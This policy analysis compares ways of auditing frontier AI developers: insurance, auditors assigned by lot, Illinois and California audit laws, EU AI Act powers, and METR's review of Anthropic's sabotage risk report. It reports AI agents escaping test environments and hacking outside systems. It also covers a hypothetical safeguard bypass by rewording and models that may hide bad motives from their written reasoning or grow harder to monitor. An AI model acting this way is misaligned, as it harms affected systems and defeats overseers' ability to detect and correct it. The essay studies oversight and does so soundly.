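Insurers seem reluctant to cover AI risks. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit what they would pay for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes this reluctance mainly to insurers being unable to see which models their customers run or whether the claimed controls exist. It also notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' security. So while insurers could replace auditors, they may be at least as likely to need them.

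Insurance is hard to price when there are few past claims. Suppose one developer has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and another has a 0.1% chance. After ten years, the first has about a 90% chance of a clean record and the second about 99%, so an insurer that looked only at past claims could hardly tell them apart.

Catastrophic losses are also larger than any insurer could cover. As an invented example, take a 0.1% yearly chance of a disaster that costs $1 trillion, and a policy that pays at most $10 billion:

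expected yearly loss to society = 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

expected yearly loss to the insurer = 0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million

A safeguard that halved the risk would be worth $500 million a year to society but only $5 million to the insurer, so the insurer would rightly refuse to pay $20 million for it. Insurance therefore gives the best incentives for moderate, fairly frequent harms, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, and the worst for the disasters that most worry people about frontier AI.

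Trout (2024) proposes a government disaster insurance program to deal with the largest losses. Developers that train models using more than a set amount of computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. The fees would help fund safety research and expert modeling of the risks. Trout recommends basing the fee on adjusted computing power, which is easy to administer. But a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one for a run of the same size, unless auditors supplied evidence of the difference.

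AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets while the developer pays them regular interest. If a defined catastrophe happens, the investors' money goes toward covering the losses. Regulators could require a minimum amount of such bonds, as they require nuclear plants to carry liability cover. The bonds would spread losses over far more capital than one insurer has, and their price would give the public a rough estimate of the danger. But investors would need inside information to price them well, and the total coverage would still be limited.

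### Assignment by lot and payment by levy

The other alternative is to apply the Gujarat system to AI. A public body would keep a list of qualified auditors, exclude any with a financial interest in the developer, and choose one at random. The body would set the auditor's fee in advance, and a levy on frontier developers would fund it.

| | Developer hires the auditor | Compulsory insurance | Lot and levy |
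|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examiner | The developer | The insurer, whom the developer chooses | A public body, at random |
| What leniency brings | Repeat business | Customers now, perhaps claims later | No extra work |
| Main evidence | Gujarat's old system, Enron | Other kinds of insurance | Gujarat's trial, as one package |
| Main weakness | The auditor wants to be rehired | Cover is far smaller than the worst losses | Few qualified auditors, political pressure |

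If six developers each needed an audit at $5 million a year, and repeat checks added 20%, the levy would have to raise $36 million a year. That is a tiny fraction of what Anthropic alone has committed to spend on computing.

Finding enough auditors would be harder. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, and more volunteered than the experiment needed. Only a handful of organizations can examine a frontier model in depth, and some of them know a lot about cyberattacks but little about biology. The public body might have to hold a separate draw for each specialty and keep each team in place for two or three years, because an auditor needs months to learn how a developer works. Long assignments give auditors and developers time to become friendly, which makes a cooling-off period more important.

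Repeat checks would be easier for AI models than for factories in one respect. A developer can keep an exact copy of the model that the auditor tested, whereas a factory's pollution can change in the days between two visits. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the tests on that copy, with the same settings and tools. The model's answers would still vary somewhat by chance, so the teams would need enough runs to tell a false report from an honest one.

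But the comparison fails for much of what an AI auditor does. Two people can measure pollution separately and compare their numbers, but they can't measure whether managers ignored a warning or whether a safety plan is adequate. If a bonus depended only on matching test results, auditors would have a reason to focus on tests and neglect interviews and records. It would be better to pay the bonus only for the measurable part and have a second team review a sample of the judgments, as PCAOB inspectors do in finance.

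Insurers could then cover ordinary losses and use the assigned auditor's findings to set premiums, so a developer with serious faults would pay more even before a regulator acted. The insurer should have no say in choosing the auditor or setting the auditor's fee, because it might prefer an auditor whose findings helped it refuse claims.

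## American laws and bills on AI auditors

In 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers, and California became the first to regulate who may audit AI systems. Developers hire their own auditors under the Illinois law, and the California laws do not require any developer to be audited. Neither state assigns auditors by lot or pays them from a levy.

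### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the act uses the same template as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, under which large frontier developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the act also requires a yearly outside audit, which goes beyond both laws.

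The audit duty applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Revenue is easy to check, but the threshold would not cover a company that spends billions of investors' money on training and sells little.

LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists what a developer's framework must cover: the assessment and mitigation of catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations, and the company's own use of its models. The developer must also send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of the risks from internal use, which outsiders otherwise know little about. According to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), the developer must report a critical safety incident to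 that agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

From January 1, 2028, the Illinois act requires an outside auditor to check every year whether the developer complies with its framework. The act prescribes the subjects the framework must cover but seems to let the developer decide most of what it promises, and vague promises are easier to keep. PwC's assessment of Facebook against "Company-specific criteria" had a similar weakness, although the Illinois act does prevent a developer from leaving out a subject.

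According to Carahsoft, a technology reseller, the auditor must also be qualified and independent, with no financial interest in the developer. The audit fee evidently doesn't count as a financial interest, since the developer hires the auditor. Carahsoft also says that a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days and sent to the emergency management agency and the attorney general.

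Only the attorney general can enforce the act. The fine is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The smallest developer the act covers, with $500 million in annual revenue, takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the largest fine for a first violation would be less than a day's revenue. Bad publicity may well cost a developer more, especially one that sells to banks or hospitals.

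### Registered auditors and voluntary verifiers in California

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register with the state, and SB 813, which creates a voluntary higher tier of independent verification organizations (IVOs). SB 813 is now law, although some essays written before September describe it as a failed bill.

AB 1405 applies to "covered" audits, which assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct one in California without registering. Checking whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework would count as a covered audit, but testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack probably wouldn't by itself, so some evaluators may never have to register.

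Registration seems to depend more on disclosure than on competence. According to a law firm's guide to the two laws on Mondaq, auditors must list the laws they audit under, their certifications and their procedures. The rules for audit reports are more useful. Each report must give the audit's scope and results, with supporting documents, and its limits. It must also state whether the company followed its own safety standards and include measures to fix any deficiencies. The auditor must sign and date a statement that the audit complied with the law, and keep the report and supporting documents for at least ten years.

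Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or take an audit if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not staff an audit with anyone who had material responsibility for its subject at the company in the preceding 12 months.

This cooling-off period does not cover auditors who join the company after the audit. An earlier version of the bill barred them from doing so for 12 months. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the signed law forbids auditors to seek or accept a job with the company only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore deliver a mild report in June and start discussing a job with the company in July. This is probably the most serious gap in the conflict-of-interest rules, because developers and auditors recruit from the same small group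 of specialists.

Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to California's Government Operations Agency, which can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the rules because their own board already supervises them.

SB 813, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces in full, requires the same agency to write the criteria for IVOs. The agency must consider an applicant's expertise, staff and independence. The company that an IVO assesses can pay it "reasonable market rates", but the payment cannot depend on the result. The IVO may still want the company to hire it again the next year, as it might under the similar rule that Brundage and colleagues proposed.

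IVOs must report to the agency and the legislature each year on their methods, governance and funding. They can redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as security allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A similar rule for the audit reports would be more valuable, because they contain the findings.

SB 813 states that nobody needs an IVO or a covered audit to develop, deploy or operate AI in California. Companies that get an audit anyway receive a modest legal benefit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The guide on Mondaq calls the phrase unclear but suggests that courts might treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

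The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed nine days after the two laws, brought their deadlines forward.

| Date | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | SB 315 takes effect | SB 813 takes effect |
| May 1, 2027 | | Criteria for IVOs due (the law allowed until January 2028) |
| December 1, 2027 | | Registry of auditors due (the law allowed until January 2029) |
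| January 1, 2028 | Annual audits begin | |
| January 1, 2029 | | Ban on covered audits by unregistered auditors begins |

### One developer under both laws

Suppose Larkspur, an imaginary frontier developer in San Francisco with $2 billion in revenue, also falls under the Illinois law. In its framework, Larkspur promises to test every model for cyberattack skills before employees use it. In 2028 an auditor discovers that a research team used a new model for two months before anyone ran the tests.

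Larkspur's managers chose this auditor and can choose another next year. The Illinois act's access rules should entitle the auditor to the test records and the logs showing when the team started using the model. It is less clear that the auditor could insist on judging whether the tests were any good if the framework promised only to run them.

Illinois officials would receive the report, and the public could read the redacted version. The attorney general could then seek a penalty of up to $1 million, or 0.05% of Larkspur's revenue, but the finding wouldn't require the attorney general to act. It also wouldn't stop anyone at Larkspur from using the model. The act gives private individuals no right to sue if the attorney general does nothing.

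Larkspur could decline an audit under California's two new laws. If it commissioned one, the report would have to mention the untested model, because an audit report must cover whether the company followed its own standards. But the auditor gives the report to Larkspur, and apparently neither law requires the company to publish it or send it to the state. SB 53 requires developers to comply with their frameworks, so the state could act on the broken promise, but only if it found out.

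Suppose the model damages a hospital's network and the hospital sues. Larkspur could cite the audit as evidence of care, but the hospital's lawyers would use it against Larkspur if the company had read the finding and changed nothing. A developer that expects a bad report therefore has a reason not to order one, so voluntary audits will tend to cover the companies that need them least.

### The plan for compulsory verification

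Newsom's executive order also asked for advice on stronger laws, after a series of incidents in which AI agents hacked other companies. One proposal would make all large frontier developers embed designated IVOs "onsite in their labs" for periodic audits. The others would have IVOs verify developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments, require an emergency shutdown mechanism that IVOs would check regularly, and widen the definition of incidents that companies must report.

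The Government Operations Agency published its answer, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 16. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the report recommends that the state set mandatory safety standards and that licensed IVOs turn them into tests. The IVOs would assess models continually with sufficient access and give regulators unredacted findings. State-ordered verification would cover training and development as well as deployment (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)).

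The agency's advisers also want the state to consider assigning auditors to developers, which would move California much closer to the Gujarat system. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous, who works at METR, on why this might matter. He told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that they can keep working with them.

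Officials could order a developer to halt a model immediately if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The order would stand during court review unless the court suspended it at the developer's request. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger. Larkspur's untested model probably wouldn't justify such an order by itself, but under the other recommendations regulators would at least have the auditor's full finding.

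Two further recommendations would fill gaps in SB 53. One would give developers 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident. The other would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, which might cover an outside evaluator working on the developer's premises. Another recommendation would fund public computing power with a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors. The surcharge could discourage audits by making them more expensive, although developers couldn't avoid it by ordering fewer if audits were compulsory.

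None of this is binding. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will probably be the one to sign or veto them. Virginia is moving in the same direction more slowly. Its legislature has told a commission to recommend how the state could license AI auditors, and may consider a bill early in 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

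### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor and one of the four outside experts on the California report, is known for the idea behind licensed private verifiers, which she calls "regulatory markets". Under this scheme, the government decides what outcomes it wants, such as an acceptably low risk of a certain kind of accident. It then licenses private regulators, and each company must buy supervision from one of them. The private regulators work out the detailed rules as well as auditing, and they compete on method and price. The government checks whether they achieve the required outcomes and can withdraw their licenses.

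Earlier versions of SB 813 would have had the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year periods, according to digests reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). These organizations would have certified AI models and withdrawn certificates from those that fell short. In a lawsuit over injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the claimant proved otherwise. This presumption would have given companies a much stronger reason to hire a verifier, but also more reason to choose a lenient one. Legislators removed both the certificates and the presumption.

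The federal FRONTIER Act would introduce licensed verifiers nationally. Congress had evidently not passed it by mid-November, when Newsom complained that there were still no federal AI rules.

The main arguments for private verifiers are expertise and speed. Most of the people who can test a frontier model work in the private sector, and a private organization can hire them faster than a government agency can. It can also change its tests within weeks of a new kind of incident, whereas SB 813 originally gave California until 2028 to write the criteria for choosing verifiers. Several organizations with different methods might also notice faults that a single agency would miss.

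The main objection is that verifiers may compete to be lenient, as the auditors in Gujarat did. Expertise is also scarce. According to a California Legislature analysis, a coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature because standards and qualified auditors did not yet exist. The coalition described the bill as a compulsory audit regime, but the signed law does not make audits compulsory. Illinois has arguably done more to answer the coalition's objection, because it gave auditors almost 18 months to prepare and guaranteed them customers afterwards.

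In Hadfield's scheme, the government guards against lenient verifiers by judging them on outcomes. That works well if bad outcomes are frequent, but catastrophes are too rare for the government to tell a careful verifier from a careless one this way. Smaller incidents would provide more evidence, though a verifier with riskier clients would look worse than it was.

The government would therefore have to check the verifiers' work directly, for example by having a second team repeat some of their tests. SB 813 lets the agency suspend an IVO that fails to follow appropriate standards, but doesn't require the agency to repeat any tests, so the agency may have to rely on complaints to learn about poor work.

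### A standards body modeled on FINRA

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a single national Frontier AI Standards Body. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that supervises brokers under SEC oversight. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe the plan in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for deception. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for releasing a model in the United States. Three days after Hassabis published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal.

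A single body would remove one problem with regulatory markets, because a developer that disliked its findings couldn't switch to another auditor. It could also compare every company's models on the same tests. But the industry would still pay for it. Nguyen and colleagues liken this arrangement to that of credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. At FINRA, governors from outside the industry must outnumber those from inside, but some of the outsiders may acquire interests of their own over time.

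Unlike FINRA, which examines brokers' accounts, a body with early access to every frontier model would also be an obvious target for foreign spies, and some of its findings would be dangerous to publish.

Nguyen and colleagues propose that funders outside the industry pay for the standards, developers pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of serving the public do the evaluations. They don't say who would supply the outside money, which is a serious omission. Their proposal on access is stronger. Developers now grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. They would instead sign multi-year agreements that tied funding and access together, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. The access would include models they use only internally, which a review in the last 30 days before release would reach too late or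 never.

They also warn that the science of measuring frontier models is not settled. They want the new body to certify a company's processes and monitor them continuously instead of certifying single versions of a model. Hassabis's 30-day test could still catch a dangerous capability just before release, so the two approaches would work better together.

### Can Washington override the state laws?

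President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. California Governor Newsom's office attacked it in *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025). The federal government also has a task force to challenge such laws, The American Bazaar reports. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so the government would have to persuade a court that the law conflicted with the Constitution or a federal statute, or get Congress to pass a new statute. In a policy framework of March 20, 2026, the administration asked Congress for power to override state AI rules, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site.

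A reasonable argument for national rules is that a developer usually releases the same model everywhere, so five state audits of it would occupy scarce experts without finding proportionally more faults. SB 813 partly addresses this by requiring California's agency to accept, where practicable, audits done for substantially similar requirements. Illinois has itself barred its cities and counties from regulating AI.

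Illinois and California passed their audit laws after the March framework appeared, without waiting for Congress, and California proposed much stronger ones in November. The federal government had produced only the voluntary White House Accord. If Congress overrode the state laws without requiring audits itself, it could abolish Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit takes place in 2028.

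## The European Union's powers over general-purpose AI models

Under the European Union's AI Act, a public authority can choose who examines an AI model and order the developer to give them access. Neither Illinois nor California has given a public authority this much power. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. These models can do many kinds of tasks, and other companies build them into their products. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to December 2027 or later. But the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains.

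### Which models carry systemic risk

A general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" under the Act if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold.

Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) sets out the duties of developers of general-purpose models. Every developer must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model carries systemic risk, the developer must also test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the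 hardware it runs on. These extra duties apply even if the developer releases the model under an open license.

### Complaints, alerts and questions: Articles 89 to 91

Article 89 gives companies that build on a model (downstream providers) the right to complain that its developer has broken the Act. If the Commission opens proceedings because of such a complaint, it must hear the complainant before it closes them. These companies use the model every day and may well notice when it doesn't match its documentation, but they also depend on the developer to supply it, which gives them a reason not to complain. Other people can use a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, both with confidentiality measures, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

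Under Article 90, a scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" on the grounds that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk (European Commission's *Article 90*). The Commission appointed the panel's 60 experts in June 2026. During their two-year term, they may not work for a developer or have a contract with one, and their declarations of interest are public (Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*). Because the term is renewable, they are probably more independent of developers than of the Commission.

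Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation that developers must keep and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. The panel can ask the Commission to send such a request. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose, deadline and the possible fines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

### Evaluations, orders and fines: Articles 92, 93 and 101

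The AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the developer has not provided enough information, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Article 92 of the AI Act describes access to the model rather vaguely, as being through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies the Commission's powers in detail, and they are surprisingly strong. The Commission can ask for the model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and the means to inspect and change the system while it runs. It can demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, because the developer could otherwise learn the tests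 and train a later model to pass them.

But Article 92 covers access to models, not a right to enter a developer's offices or question its engineers. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards, but the company presumably decides who speaks. The inspectors in Iraq could interview people and copy records on the spot, and they got some of their best evidence that way.

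Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has substantiated, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding instead. In urgent cases, it can act before opening proceedings that could lead to a fine, and it can keep a model off the market if the evidence at first sight points to a violation (a prima facie finding).

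Article 101 caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% cap applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. Larkspur, the imaginary developer with $2 billion in revenue, could face a fine of up to $60 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act's rules, giving false information, refusing access or ignoring an order. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

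### One alert, from the panel to an order

Suppose several members of the panel suspect that a popular model can break into hospital networks with little human help. To issue an alert, they need the support of a simple majority of the panel's members (Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025)), or 31 of the 60. They then send the facts and their reasons to the AI Office over a secure channel.

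The AI Office informs the AI Board, which represents the member states, and asks the developer for its cyber test results. The developer replies that its safeguards block such requests. Because the panel has reported a systemic risk, the AI Office can consult the Board and evaluate the model without first showing that the reply was inadequate. The Commission orders access to the model with and without its safeguards, and appoints two panel members as evaluators, which it can do without a public call.

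They find that a simple change of wording gets past the safeguards. The developer could then offer to fix them and withhold the model from new customers until the fix works. If it refused, the Commission could order the restriction and fine the company if it ignored the order.

Under the Act, the Commission "may" use these powers after an alert but does not have to, so it could also stop at any point. The article on alerts gives the panel no right to an answer and no right to go to court if the Commission does nothing.

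### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

The Act states its duties in general terms. A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025, describes how a company can fulfill them. According to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, companies have an incentive to sign because regulators will assume that those that follow the Code comply with the Act. Before releasing each model, signatories must send the AI Office a report that includes the results of any external evaluations (Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

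OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral have signed. Meta publicly refused in July 2025, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show in some other way that they meet them.

Under the Code, models with systemic risk should be tested by qualified independent evaluators as well as by their developers. The evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, skill in testing models and good information security. The developer must give them adequate access, information and time. Depending on the risk, adequate access could range from API queries to a full view of the model's internals, and the developer is the first to judge what is adequate.

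The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exceptions. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the Code, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The first exception saves scarce experts from retesting every minor update. But it relies partly on comparable benchmark scores, which could miss a new kind of behavior, just as no internal audit had tested for AutoGPT. The second could excuse quite a few developers while so few organizations can evaluate models. A developer that uses it is still supposed to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

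The legal basis for requiring outside testing is also open to dispute. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, calls external testing of very capable models an obligation under the Act. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2504080025*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, argues that the Act allows either internal or external testing and that the Code should have made outside assessment voluntary. This reading is reasonable, because Article 55 requires evaluations without saying who must do them. To justify requiring outside testing, the AI Office relies on the article's wider duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. If a court preferred the lobbyists' reading, a company that hasn't signed the Code could comply by testing its own models.

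The AI Office also wants to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a draft to experts from 19 organizations in July 2026. The experts asked for clearer criteria on financial and managerial independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Developers would still choose their evaluators, but a published score would make it harder for them to present a friendly consultant as independent.

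### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, though Mondaq dates them August 29. About 10 companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety, and about 20 received questions on copyright and training data (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. The safety questions covered outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release, and the Commission enclosed guidance on how an external evaluation should work.

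The companies replied, but it isn't clear that they had to. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq calls the AI Office's requests legally binding in general, but says that for AI systems, rather than models, replying to a "simple" request is voluntary and only a false or misleading reply can lead to a fine. For models, Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a request under Article 91.

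Virkkunen then called a special meeting of the scientific panel on October 9 to discuss the incidents in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies had escaped their test environments. On November 6 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, some of which the panel had helped write. The Commission asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

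Some newspapers called this an investigation. By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any violation, fine, restriction of a model or evaluation under Article 92. The stronger powers are therefore untested, but four months is a short time in EU enforcement, so this doesn't show that the Commission is unwilling to use them.

### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so some lawyers think the Act doesn't apply to the incident. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

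The official's reading is sensible policy, since the owner of a hacked server suffers the same harm whether or not the model was on sale, but it is less secure as law. It would also bring the Commission in only after a model had escaped, whereas test environments are examined to find weaknesses before that happens. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Developers could challenge such an evaluation in court if the model was not close to being released in Europe, and the Commission would find it even harder to reach a model that a company uses only internally in California.

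### Staff, evidence and political pressure

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Spread evenly over the 10 or so companies that received safety questions, that is three or four people each, which is few but not negligible in so small a field. The panel adds expertise, but its members presumably have other jobs. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it won't have to rely on developers' results (etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026)).

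For now the Commission mostly relies on the companies. Virkkunen told ECO that they had reported incidents as required, but that the Commission lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If so, better questionnaires will help only a little, because a company can't report an escape it hasn't noticed. In November several civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results. They also wanted the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

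Most of the leading developers are American, and President Trump threatened tariffs in 2025 over foreign digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. That could make the Commission hesitate to recall an American model. However, in July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million under a separate law on digital markets. The Commission also has an interest of its own, because Virkkunen wants European models developed faster to reduce dependence on American and Chinese ones. An order against OpenAI could therefore look like industrial policy even if the evidence was good, so having outside experts gather that evidence would help.

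### An auditor the Commission appoints and one the company invites

| | Expert appointed by the Commission | Evaluator chosen under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The Commission, from an open call, a standing list or the panel | The developer |
| Access | What the Commission orders, up to that of the developer's employees | What the developer considers adequate |
| Usual moment | After an alert, or when answers are insufficient | Before release |
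| Who acts on a finding | The Commission, which can restrict the model | The developer, which also reports to the AI Office |

When a developer is uncooperative, an expert appointed by the Commission has a much stronger position than an invited evaluator. The developer can object to the appointment but can't veto it, and the Commission may dismiss the expert because of an objection only if the objection proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert is unsuitable. An invited evaluator, like the private verifiers in most American bills, depends on the developer to choose it again.

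An evaluator invited by the developer is more likely to test a model in time to prevent harm than an expert whom the Commission appoints after an alert. If a dangerous model goes on sale on March 1, the evaluator could test it in February, while an expert appointed in April could only limit the harm. The two could work well together, because developers would have less reason to offer a shallow evaluation if they expected the Commission to send its own experts afterward.

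The Commission would have to draw its experts from a small profession. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with developers in at least the previous 12 months. A strict reading of this rule would exclude many of the people who know frontier models best, while a loose one would admit evaluators who hope to work for the developer again. Commission rules also require experts to stay independent during their appointment but set no cooling-off period, so an expert who examined a model could go to work for its developer within a week of finishing. By contrast, outside lawyers who see the confidential file on a developer's behalf must report any job they take with that developer or a competitor for three years after the investigation.

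## METR's evaluators inside Anthropic

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer decides how much an invited evaluator may see. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, roughly the same access as its own risk staff, although no law required this. METR had already worked with Anthropic for years, at first with far less access and on terms that gave the company much more control.

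### From testing models to reviewing risk reports

METR started as a team within the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, and became a separate organization in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. Its early work consisted of short tests of new models, under confidentiality terms and without formal rights of access. When the team tested GPT-4 for OpenAI, it said that to judge the model reliably it would need the final version and the chance to train it further, and it had neither. METR later stressed that such tests were not audits. Its staff worried that the public would think METR officially oversaw the AI companies and would speak up if it saw anything alarming.

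METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* explains that donors fund METR, while the companies provide access and free use of their models. In August 2026 METR said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. If Anthropic ended the relationship, METR would lose access but not income, so it is in a better position than the auditors in Gujarat. But METR needs access for its research, so it still has a reason not to annoy a company too much.

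### The 2025 sabotage review

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own as "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published the same day, describes how METR checked this claim.

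On August 20, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted draft, an internal review, sample data from tests of the model's behavior, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Claude Opus 4 had not reached a certain capability threshold. METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability.

Anthropic was too confident in one of its answers, which indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalized for writing down bad motives may learn to stop writing about them without losing them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

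METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but a single interview is weak evidence. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone into the newer models.

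METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory have learned to misbehave by instinct, without reasoning about it in writing, though METR thought this unlikely. Anthropic fixed many of the faults METR found in earlier drafts, and the number of significant issues fell from six to three. Publishing that count partly provides the disclosure of repaired faults that Manheim and colleagues want, but it doesn't show what was wrong.

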